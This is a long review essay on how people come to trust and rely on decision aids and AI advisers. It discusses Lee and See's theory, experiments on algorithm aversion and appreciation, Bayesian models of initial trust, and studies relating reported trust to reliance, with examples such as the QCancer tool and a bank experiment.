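Lee and See brought this work together in 2004. In their theory, a person's beliefs about an aid produce an attitude of trust, this attitude produces an intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

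Beliefs about an aid concern its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does, including how reliably it has worked so far. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether someone is using it for what they intended. The doctor might trust QCancer because its past estimates were good, because she knows it combines sensible risk factors, or because its designers meant it for general practitioners deciding on referrals.

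People also infer one of these from another. If the doctor knows how QCancer works, she can guess how well it will perform on a patient unlike any she has seen. Trust based on several of these is fairly stable, but trust based on performance alone can collapse after a few bad results.

According to Lee and See, people form trust by analysis, by analogy and by feeling. In analysis, a person reasons from evidence, such as an aid's error rate or a description of its method. In analogy, a person bases trust on a category or a reputation. People trust an engineer they have never met, for example, because they trust how engineers are trained and regulated. Feeling is the emotional response to an aid, such as unease after a surprise or comfort with a familiar voice. It can shift trust before the person has thought about what happened.

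In Lee and See's theory, trust matters most when an aid is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. This is close to the third view, that trust takes over where calculation stops. But Lee and See also hold that trust is always part of how beliefs lead to action, so it should have some influence even when people have useful information.

The theory distinguishes several ways in which trust can fail to match an aid. Someone may trust the aid too much or too little overall. Her trust may have poor resolution, meaning that it hardly changes even when the aid improves a lot. It may also lack specificity, as when a doctor has one general opinion of QCancer instead of relying on it for bowel cancer and doubting it for a cancer it predicts badly.

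Trusting people are not necessarily gullible, and they may still watch for errors. Lee and See describe a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman whose result surprised researchers. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low caught only 18.7%.

### Competence and feeling

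Much of this theory is compatible with calculation. Performance and process are evidence of accuracy, and analysis is a form of calculation. Even analogy can be sensible, because a good reputation is usually some evidence of quality. Williamson could call all of this a rough estimate of the chance that the aid is right.

Trust based on judged competence therefore gives the second view only weak support. Trust based on feeling supports it better, because a feeling can change while the judgement of competence stays the same. A doctor might consider two aids equally accurate and still be more comfortable acting on one of them.

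Lee and See cite research by Nass and Lee in which dominant people preferred a computer that told them what they should "definitely" do, and submissive people preferred one that said "perhaps". If a confident tone is a sign of accuracy, it should attract both groups, because the computer's accuracy doesn't depend on the user's personality. But people don't always follow the computer they prefer, so the view also needs support from experiments in which feelings change decisions.

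### Turning away from a machine that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported the best-known evidence that people treat machines differently from other advisers. In the first experiment, 361 people used facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of their own, and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

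The model forecast better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better than the human, yet these participants were among the least likely to choose it. The pattern also appeared when the human forecaster was a stranger, so attachment to one's own forecasts cannot explain all of it.

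In the student task, participants who saw the model perform were right to lower their estimate of its accuracy. Those who had seen no forecasts guessed that it would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, it did so about 18% of the time. However, this disappointing record was a poor reason to prefer a forecaster with a worse one.

The larger airline experiment, with 1,036 participants, gives a better view of what they believed:

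| Average miss, in ranks | Belief of people who saw no forecasts | Belief of people who saw both | Actual miss in the forecasts they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Participant | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People who saw both sets of forecasts estimated their own errors almost perfectly but overestimated the model's by about half. Their estimate of the model's errors was less accurate than that of people who had seen no forecasts, even though they had better information about the model. An attitude that makes a machine's mistakes seem larger would produce this pattern.

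Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how many of the 50 states they and the model would each rank perfectly, and the answers count against that reading. People who had seen no forecasts expected 30 from the model and 17 from themselves, while those who had seen both their own and the model's forecasts expected 16 and 9. Both estimates were roughly half as high in the second group, but still too high, since the model ranked 6 states perfectly and people ranked 2. On this measure, participants judged the model no more harshly than themselves.

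Beliefs don't account for the whole effect. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A calculating person would have no reason to prefer either, so a small liking for human judgement could decide the choice. However, Dietvorst and colleagues asked about beliefs only after participants had chosen, and someone who has just rejected a model may exaggerate its faults to justify herself.

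Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, an error would be a worse sign in a machine, because the machine would repeat it. But participants in the first experiment got no feedback during the ten forecasts that counted, and those in the airline experiments made only one forecast, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

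A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference. If people wanted to correct the algorithm's errors, being allowed larger adjustments should have made them more willing to use it. They seem to have wanted some control over the result, and that preference need not involve trust.

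### The same advice under another label

Many people prefer a machine's advice to other people's before they have seen the machine err. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice but changed its stated source. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people. For forecasts of where songs would place in the charts, the figures were 0.37 and 0.21.

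Even when participants were predicting how attractive one stranger would find another, they gave advice more weight if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm (0.38) than from other people (0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to forecast this result, and on average the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people. By then many academics believed in a general aversion to algorithms, although the 2015 experiments had shown a narrower effect.

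The two sets of findings are compatible because people begin with high expectations of machines and lower them when they see mistakes. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone a track record, and 66% of participants chose the algorithm over their own estimate. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% did.

The label on a piece of advice is evidence, even when the number is the same. If most algorithms a person has come across were good at arithmetic, the word "algorithm" is a reason to move further towards the number. Participants in the airline task rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.8 out of 5 and in the human estimate at 2.7. In the weight experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight, as one would expect if they understood what calculation can do.

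Another experiment by Logg and colleagues can be used to check this reply. They told some of their 671 participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had produced it from 314 people's estimates. The best weight to give the advice is about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm, but participants gave 0.24 and 0.34. They were right to give the algorithm more weight, but the difference was far too small, so even if it reflected appreciation of algorithms, they still relied on the algorithm too little.

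Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to either human or algorithmic advice, and they were less accurate than the online participants when the advice came from an algorithm. This looks like overconfidence in their own judgement.

The harmful effects of labelling advice as coming from an AI are harder for the calculation view to explain. In an experiment with real payments, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them and for third parties. It resembles what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in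 which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

It can be rational to follow advice that contradicts one's own assessment, since advice one already agrees with doesn't change one's decision. The participants may have reasoned well from a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy, as Collins argued about the workers who predicted students' results.

This reply is weaker when people have information in front of them that makes the AI's answer unlikely. A calculating person should take that information into account, however good she believes AI to be in general. Her belief in the AI's accuracy can justify following its answer only if the belief is strong enough to outweigh the evidence against that answer.

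Later research has moved away from asking whether people like or dislike algorithms. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveyed economic experiments published from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that the results fit neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general appreciation of them. People underuse helpful systems in some settings and rely too much on poor ones in others, depending on what they know, what they stand to gain and which institution is behind the system. Some also refuse AI on principle, for instance to protect their own agency. This variation does not show whether the people in each setting were calculating.

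### A banker in the loop

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a German savings bank that tested how a human presence affects investors. Customers decided whether to invest in each of ten real personal loans, with €100 to use for each, then received advice and decided again. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker. At least 10% of participants would receive real money from one of their decisions, chosen at random.

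The analysis covers 130 customers. On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when the advice came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, a banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 15.5 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in the advice and among the customers. Whether customers knew the banker had used an AI made no detectable difference.

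Customers may simply have believed that bankers improve the advice. Yang and colleagues addressed this possibility with an online experiment in which everyone saw the same recommendations and learned that their adviser was right about 70% of the time. Among the 87 participants in the analysis, a banker's involvement still raised agreement by about 7 points after adjustments. Before the experiment, participants expected a banker to be right less than 70% of the time, so they had not overestimated bankers' accuracy.

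This is close to the test that the calculation view seems least likely to pass, since the stated accuracy was the same and only the source changed. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and secure people feel about relying on an adviser. They distinguish it from cognitive trust, a judgement of the adviser's competence. In their analysis, a banker's presence increased agreement through emotional trust only among people who had been unsure of their own decisions.

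The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. When Yang and colleagues took emotional trust into account, the effect of the banker fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remained unexplained. Their questions about cognitive trust, which were meant to test the rival explanation, also formed an unreliable scale, even after they dropped the worst item. An unreliable scale can easily miss a real effect.

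They also report that the banker had a larger effect for risky loans (21 points) than for safer ones (9 points, not statistically significant). A rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that this difference could be due to chance.

A calculating customer might also prefer a banker because a banker, unlike software, can share the blame if a loan goes bad. Yang and colleagues asked 87 online participants who was responsible for the decision and found no clear effect, though a sample that small could have missed one. A customer may also be more willing to believe a stated accuracy of 70% when a professional has looked at the advice. Both explanations are possible, but neither follows from measured beliefs about accuracy. The result is still among the best evidence that the source of advice influences people beyond how good the advice seems.

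The influence helped in this case because seven of the ten recommendations were correct. Customers who heard from a banker earned more from their final decisions, but the same reassurance would have cost them money if the advice had been worse.

### Advisers who share a person's reasons

Trust between people often grows out of shared values, so people might prefer an AI that reasons as they do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated agreement about what to do from agreement about why. Its 121 participants answered a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work, each with replies from three AI advisers.

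The questionnaire implied that someone who puts caring for others above achievement should go to the party. One adviser recommended going because it would show that she cared. A second recommended going because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting oneself. Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

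In 40% of their choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that agreed with them on both counts 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. If shared values alone produced trust, participants should have picked the adviser that agreed on both counts at least as often as the one that shared only their reasons. When two advisers both recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference.

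A person weighing what she could learn from each adviser might well choose this way. An adviser who shares both her reasons and her conclusion tells her little, while one who shares her reasons but reaches a different conclusion may have noticed something she missed. On this reading, shared reasons are evidence that an objection is relevant to her goals. The study cannot confirm this, because it recorded which adviser participants wanted and not whether they followed the advice. Participants' questionnaire answers also only implied which decision they favoured, and nobody asked them what they would do.

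When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say, they no longer clearly preferred any kind. They wanted none of them in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

People with the clearest priorities among their values were especially reluctant to accept a draft. They turned down every adviser in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for people whose values were more evenly balanced, even though one adviser had agreed with their values on every dilemma. They may have had more to lose from a message that misrepresented them, or they may have wanted to speak for themselves.

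## The view that trust takes over where calculation stops

A doctor can look up how often QCancer was right about the patients its developers tested it on, but she can't know whether it is right about her current patient without sending him for tests, and other patients are waiting. On the third view, she calculates with what she knows and relies on trust for the rest. It is hard to say in advance where calculation will stop.

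### Trust as a way of reducing complexity

In *Trust and Power*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that a person without any trust could not get up in the morning, because she would have to be ready for everything that might happen. The world contains more possibilities than anyone can respond to, so people need some way of ignoring most of them.

*Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) explains how trust reduces the number of possible futures a person has to consider. Prediction can do this too, because someone who understands causes can set aside unlikely outcomes, but nobody has time to do that for everything. Trust is quicker, since to trust is "to live as if certain rationally possible futures will not occur". A doctor who trusts QCancer acts as if it couldn't be wrong about her patient, without considering possible sources of error such as a mistyped symptom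 or a rare condition.

In their account, trust requires some knowledge, because a person who knows nothing can only gamble. Starting from her experience, she makes a "leap" beyond what the evidence supports and then stops looking for more evidence. Williamson could accept everything before the leap as rough calculation.

Lewis and Weigert point out that distrust simplifies life too. A doctor who ignores every figure from QCancer also avoids having to judge each one. The need to reduce complexity can therefore explain why people settle on an attitude, but not which one.

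Lewis and Weigert were writing about relationships between people, which a doctor can't have with QCancer. But they also describe what Luhmann called system trust, which people place in institutions such as money or the law as long as everything seems in order. This fits a decision aid better, because the doctor has never met QCancer's developers but sees the tool working normally in her practice software every day.

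### Deciding how to decide

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, list what people can do when they stop calculating. A second-order decision is a choice of strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. As a rough generalisation, they suggest that rational people try to minimise the total of the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. The burden of deciding includes time, money, anxiety, boredom and responsibility.

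The doctor could adopt a rule, such as referring every patient whose QCancer figure is above 5%. This takes thought once and almost none afterwards, but it will be wrong for some patients. She could adopt a presumption and accept QCancer's figure unless something about the patient gives her a reason not to. She could make a routine of rereading the symptoms she has typed in. She could take a small step, such as ordering a cheap blood test before deciding about the referral. Or she could delegate the decision and do whatever QCancer's figure implies.

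Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit thought delegation made sense when a decision was burdensome and a trustworthy delegate was available. They had spouses and government agencies in mind, and delegating to them shifts the work to other people. A decision aid spares other people nearly all of that work, so delegating to a machine should be more tempting. But the person who delegates still has to watch for mistakes, which may take as much effort as making the decision.

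Of these strategies, presumption is the most like trust as Lewis and Weigert describe it. The doctor acts as if QCancer were right without having found out whether it is. But she remains open to reasons for abandoning the presumption, whereas someone who has made the leap to trust has stopped looking for them.

A defender of the calculation view can reply that choosing the least burdensome strategy is also calculation, one level up. This fairly describes a health service that compares error rates before setting a referral rule. But it can't be true at every level, because comparing strategies takes time, and someone would have to decide how carefully to compare them. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit accept that people rarely choose a strategy consciously. More often, one comes to mind after a quick look at the situation.

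Calculation therefore has to stop somewhere, but habit could take over instead of trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of everyday chatbot use, found no detectable link between trusting chatbots and verifying what they say. The correlation was 0.01, with an uncertainty range of −0.15 to 0.17. People may check answers out of habit rather than distrust. However, the survey relied on self-reports and could have missed a weak link.

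### Initial trust as a prior belief

Bayesian statistics offers a simple model of how trust and calculation could work together. A person starts with a prior belief about how accurate an aid is and revises it as evidence comes in. The prior can be written as a number of imagined answers. Suppose a trusting user starts as if she had already seen the aid give 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and a sceptic as if he had seen 10 of each. She expects it to be right 90% of the time and he expects 50%. Both then add the real answers they see:

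expected accuracy = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) / (all imagined answers + all observed answers)

If the aid gets 8 of its first 10 answers right, the trusting user expects 26/30, or 87%, and the sceptic 18/30, or 60%. After 160 right answers out of 200, they expect 81% and 77%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points before any answers are observed to 27 and then to 4. After *n* observed answers it is 40 × 20/(20 + *n*) points, regardless of how many were right.

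Suppose the trusting user and the sceptic are each right 70% of the time without the aid. When the aid disagrees with her, the trusting user follows it from the start. The sceptic ignores it at first, even after it gets 8 out of 10 answers right. If it goes on being right 80% of the time, his estimate of its accuracy reaches 70% after 40 answers, and he follows it from then on. Until then, they do opposite things on the same evidence, and neither has reasoned badly. The trusting user does better here only because the aid is good. If it were right 60% of the time, she would follow it for 40 answers before her estimate fell to 70%.

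This example combines calculation and trust because the prior doesn't come from evidence about this aid. A defender of the calculation view could still count the whole example as calculation, since a prior is a belief about accuracy. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a model of this kind to predict how people's trust ratings change. The model allows a failure to count for more than a success, as it did for most of the 39 people whose ratings they analysed.

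Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the model to 130 people and interpreted the starting values as earlier good and bad experience with automation in general. Participants looked for human figures in drone photographs with a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. After each of 100 rounds, they saw whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. The model fit the ratings of 91 participants fairly closely.

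For those 91, the average starting values amount to 232 good experiences and 128 bad ones, or 64% trust. Each success added about 2.2 to the good total and each failure about 1.9 to the bad. A hundred rounds would add about 210 to a starting total of 360, so participants' initial trust still outweighed everything they saw in the experiment. This comparison probably overstates how stubborn they were, because the model also gives a high starting total to anyone whose ratings are steady.

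### Trust that does not update, and feeling

The other 39 participants fit the example less well. Chung and Yang call 14 of them oscillators, because their ratings swung up and down far more than the detector's record could explain. The other 25, whom they call disbelievers, started at about 18% trust, and for them a failure counted 15 times as much as a success. With those values and a detector that is right 66% of the time, trust would eventually settle at about 11%, so the disbelievers would never come to trust the detector as the sceptic in the example does after 40 answers.

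A low trust rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since a detector that is wrong a third of the time may not deserve much trust, but the disbelievers' distrust lowered their scores. Participants also had to keep a drifting circle centred on another screen, which they could not see while they looked at the photographs. Disbelievers accepted the detector's verdict without looking in 18% of rounds, compared with 42% for the participants who fitted the model. The disbelievers did not find threats significantly more accurately, and they did worse at the circle task. They averaged 963 points out of 1,500, compared with 1,082 for those who fitted the model.

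The example also leaves out feeling. Lewis and Weigert wrote that trust without emotional content would be nothing more than a cold-blooded prediction, which is a fair description of adding up imagined answers. They suggested that the more trust depends on emotion, the less contrary evidence will weaken it. One could imitate this by giving an emotionally attached user a prior of 1,800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. But the same numbers would describe someone who had actually seen 2,000 answers, and only that person would have good grounds for discounting a week of frequent errors.

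### When each should dominate

The example also suggests that initial trust should matter most where feedback is scarce. Initial trust matters for as long as the trusting user and the sceptic would act differently, which depends partly on feedback. If they never learn the right answers, the gap between their expectations stays at 40 points. A doctor may wait weeks to hear whether a patient she referred had cancer, and may never hear about one she sent home. Trust can also reduce feedback, because a user who has stopped checking sees only the errors that cause obvious trouble.

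The effort of checking matters too. Suppose both users disagree with the aid's first answer, and assume again that errors are independent and that a check reveals the truth. The trusting user expects the aid to be right in 79% of disagreements, and the sceptic expects 30%. She therefore expects checking to correct her in 21% of cases, and he expects it to correct him in 30%. If the effort of checking is equivalent to less than 21% of the value of a right answer, both users check and find the truth, whatever their initial trust. If it is equivalent to more than 30%, neither checks, and she follows the aid while he keeps his own answer solely because their initial trust differs.

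The effort of checking is measured as a share of what a right answer is worth, so trust can play a role when the stakes are low, just as it can when checking is slow.

| | Trust should dominate when | Calculation should dominate when |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | people seldom learn the right answer | people learn it after most decisions |
| Checking cost | checking is slow, or takes expertise they lack | checking is quick and easy |
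| Stakes | a mistake matters too little to justify checking | a mistake is serious and checking is possible |

People describe their own habits in roughly these terms. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of people who use language models, 38% said they always verified the answers and 51% said they did so selectively. Many deliberately skipped checking for simple facts or when little was at stake. In most cases, however, people seemed not to check because they lacked knowledge of the subject. These results are self-reported, and the 38% figure is probably too high.

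The prediction about stakes is the least secure. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observed that people simplify when the stakes are very low, but also when they are very high, because they want to be relieved of the choice. A frightened patient may let someone else decide for that reason. In a later essay, *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) went further, arguing that trust is needed only when the possible damage is greater than the advantage sought, and that otherwise the decision is a matter of rational calculation. But a banker who could lose ten times what he stands to gain can still calculate if he knows the odds, so high stakes prevent calculation only when the odds are also unknown.

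Unfortunately, the odds become harder to establish as the stakes rise. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks drafts written by an AI. Checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below

threshold = time needed to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one)

In his example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. The threshold is then about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below that, the worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If a missed error wasted only 60 minutes, 29 clean drafts would be enough. If it wasted 6,000, he would need almost 3,600.

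Few people will ever check 3,600 drafts, so someone who stops checking when a mistake would be very serious has almost certainly gone beyond the evidence. This is the leap that Lewis and Weigert describe. Lijo's figures also show that misplaced trust loses more time than misplaced suspicion. With an AI that makes errors in more than about 8.5% of drafts, a worker who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the missed errors are counted, compared with 7 minutes for a worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does.

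Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, also found that raising the stakes can make trust either more or less useful. They simulated populations of players who meet repeatedly and can cooperate with or exploit each other. Some players check what their partner did after every round. Others check only occasionally after a run of cooperation, which Han and colleagues treat as trust. The trusting strategy did best when checking took a lot of effort, relationships were long and the interaction was of intermediate importance. At high stakes, the effort of checking every round is small by comparison. Partners in this model can exploit trust, so the model fits a shop's sales chatbot better than it fits QCancer.

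Long relationships favour trust in this model, whereas in the example with the sceptic, experience makes initial trust matter less. Both can be true, because repeated feedback weakens the attitude a person starts with, and a good record then gives her grounds for a different kind of trust, in which she stops checking. Measuring trust only once, at the end of an experiment, can't distinguish this later trust from the initial attitude.

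### Small worlds and large worlds

So far, the question has been whether to follow the aid. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that this question is often too narrow. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision aid recommends the left path, correctly stating that it is shorter, and the hiker takes it. But the path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. By the usual standard, nothing went wrong, because the hiker trusted accurate advice.

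Benk and Sokol point out that following an aid is delegation, only one of the strategies Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list. The hiker could have waited for the fog to lift, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Researchers who study trust calibration examine whether the aid is trustworthy enough to delegate to, and they tend to treat that as the main decision.

They also object that calibration assumes a known right answer, since without one nobody can say how trustworthy the aid is. It also assumes that the user's goals and options are fixed, but an aid may change what its user wants while advising her, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

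These conditions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where people can list the possible states and consequences, and may know the probabilities or be able to find them out. In large worlds, some of the states, consequences or options are unknown, and nobody can find them out in time. Benk and Sokol note that Leonard Savage, whose work underlies Bayesian decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds. The example of the trusting user and the sceptic describes a small world, because every answer is either right or wrong and the aid's accuracy never changes.

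Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which an aid could help:

1. choosing among the available options
2. choosing a strategy for making the decision
3. working out the goals, options and criteria

Most aids help only with the choice among options. Users calibrate their trust one level up, when they decide whether to rely on the aid at all. The doctor's problem can involve all three. A colonoscopy can show whether her patient has colorectal cancer. But if he is 88, frail and unwilling to have surgery, whether to refer him depends on what he wants from treatment, and QCancer's 10% doesn't help her determine that.

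Decision theorists reply that trust calibration needs a better formal definition, such as the one Guo and colleagues built on an ideal decision-maker. Jessica Hullman and colleagues, whom Benk and Sokol also discuss, found that experiments often leave the participant's decision problem underspecified. They argued that without defined pay-offs, researchers can describe what participants do but can't rigorously show that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol answer that this formal approach works only when the decision problem is already settled, which excludes the settings of most interest.

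Hullman and colleagues are right that a claim of over-reliance needs a standard. Benk and Sokol admit that their alternative, judging the process instead of the outcome, is hard to apply because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success. A decision theorist could add shelter to the hiker's pay-offs, and a better aid might then have recommended the other path, but only if somebody had thought of shelter before the storm.

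The objection also limits how far experiments can test the idea that trust takes over where calculation stops. Calculation is most likely to fail in large worlds, but researchers who want to score people's reliance use small-world tasks, such as guessing a stranger's weight or the share of blue pixels on a screen. These tasks can show how quickly initial trust gives way to evidence, but not what a doctor relies on when no evidence she could collect would settle the question.

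## Does the trust people report predict what they do?

If trust influences people in its own right, those who report more trust in an aid should follow more of its advice, and changing their trust should change what they do. A correlation between reported trust and reliance can't show that this view is right, because people who rely on an aid by calculation would probably also say they trust it and follow its advice when they consider it accurate. But a missing correlation would count against the view that trust has its own influence, as would a change in trust that didn't change behaviour.

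### Doctors who trust more

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists with 15 years' experience on average. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the doctors set a slider on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw where an AI had placed the lesion on the same scale, and could then move the slider. The AI was wrong about five of the lesions. The doctors knew it was right about 80% of the time, but not which lesions it had misjudged. Afterwards they rated their agreement with five statements such as "I believe in the system".

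Trust explained 5.8% of the variance in doctors' weight of advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Doctors who reported more trust switched to correct advice more often when their first answer was wrong, but they also abandoned correct answers more often when the advice was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variance in these two rates. Its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so the reported figures appear to be unsquared correlations.

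Doctors who reported more trust thus tended to follow the AI more in general, but were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. With each extra point on the five-point trust scale, doctors accepted right advice about 5 percentage points more often and resisted wrong advice about 7 points less often. In cases where only the doctor or only the AI was right, the AI was right 71% of the time. Over 100 such cases, doctors with one more point of trust would correct three or four more mistakes and introduce two more, so they should have been slightly more accurate overall.

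Hardly any of the doctors trusted the AI enough to benefit much. They switched to its answer in 11% of these cases, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. Copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. These figures make the doctors look slightly worse than they were, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, even when the doctor was undecided. Still, a calculating doctor who knew her own accuracy would have followed the AI far more often.

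More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. Trust accounted for only part of the difference in reliance, so something else about experience, perhaps confidence in their own judgment, also made them keep their answers.

### Similar correlations elsewhere

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found a similar correlation among 298 online participants. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted which of 15 students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Reported trust correlated 0.25 with how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's. Among the 146 who gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, trust also correlated 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer when the two disagreed.

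Agreement with an AI is a poor measure of reliance on it. Someone whose first answers match the AI's on 14 students out of 15 will agree with it about 93% of the time even if she ignores it. Agreement may also cause trust, rather than result from it, if she comes to trust the AI because it keeps confirming what she thinks. Measuring how often she switches her answer avoids the first problem, because it counts only cases in which the AI contradicted her.

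*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports the strongest links between trust and behavior. Its 131 participants either sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then, on a later day, with AI advice. They rated their trust five times during the second session. Average trust correlated at 0.37 with accepting advice and at 0.43 with switching to it. As with the dermatologists, people who trusted the AI more were helped more by correct advice and harmed more by wrong advice.

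| Study | People | When they rated trust | Correlation with following advice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 223 | after the task | 0.24 | 6% |
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 | after the task | 0.25 | 6% |
| Peters and Scharlau | 131 | five times during the task | 0.37 to 0.43 | 14% to 18% |

The correlation of 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is at the top of this range, so the trust people report is related to what they do but does not predict it well.

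### Asking about trust first

All of these participants rated their trust after they had begun using the advice. Daschner and Obermaier (2022), in *Algorithm aversion? On the influence of advice accuracy on trust in algorithmic advice*, measured trust beforehand. Their 389 participants, mostly students in Germany, forecast a product's sales for the coming week from a chart of the previous 14 weeks. Some expected advice from an algorithm and others from a colleague at the same firm, but both groups received the same advice. Before the first forecast, everyone rated their adviser's competence, honesty and concern for their interests, and said how willing they were to depend on it.

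People who trusted the colleague more gave the colleague's advice more weight, about 0.06 more for each point on a seven-point scale. Neither people's beliefs about the algorithm, including its competence, nor their willingness to depend on it detectably predicted how far they followed its first piece of advice. They still followed it, with a median weight of 0.49. However, Daschner and Obermaier analysed the two groups separately, and finding a clear link in only one group does not prove that the groups differ.

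After one round, participants learned how far off they and the adviser had been and rated their trust again. This time, trust in the algorithm did predict how much weight people gave its advice. The third view implies roughly the reverse, that initial trust should matter most before anyone has seen a record. One explanation is that the first ratings were little more than guesses about something participants knew only as "an algorithm", and people didn't act on them. The later link could also arise without trust affecting behavior, because some participants had received good advice and others bad, and a bad record would lower both their ratings and their use of the advice.

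One group's behaviour is harder to explain in that way. When the adviser turned out to be about as accurate as the participants, their belief in its trustworthiness dropped sharply, whether it was the colleague (from 4.85 to 3.35) or the algorithm (from 5.09 to 3.65). They also gave the colleague's advice less weight (from 0.44 to 0.28), but the weight they gave the algorithm's advice barely changed (from 0.42 to 0.41). People therefore trusted the algorithm much less but kept using it as before. This was sensible, because averaging two equally good forecasts usually gives a better forecast than either one alone. The contrast between the two advisers only just reached statistical significance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

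### Preferring one adviser and using another

People's preferences between human and machine advisers seem to predict their behaviour no better. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2024) ran two investment experiments with real payments, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 people over 26. Participants first rated which kind of adviser they would prefer, from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). In each round they chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again.

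In the first experiment in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, participants slightly preferred humans, with an average preference score of 57. Yet they used AI advice about as much as human advice, with an average weight of 0.43, and the second experiment gave the same result. People with strong preferences did take more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred. The psychological factors that predicted preferences differed from those that predicted use. How people said they intended to use the advice predicted their behaviour better than which adviser they preferred.

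A preference of 57 out of 100 is so mild that one wouldn't expect it to affect behaviour much, and someone who prefers a human may still trust an AI. But Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, reached a similar conclusion in two forecasting studies, where people's preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

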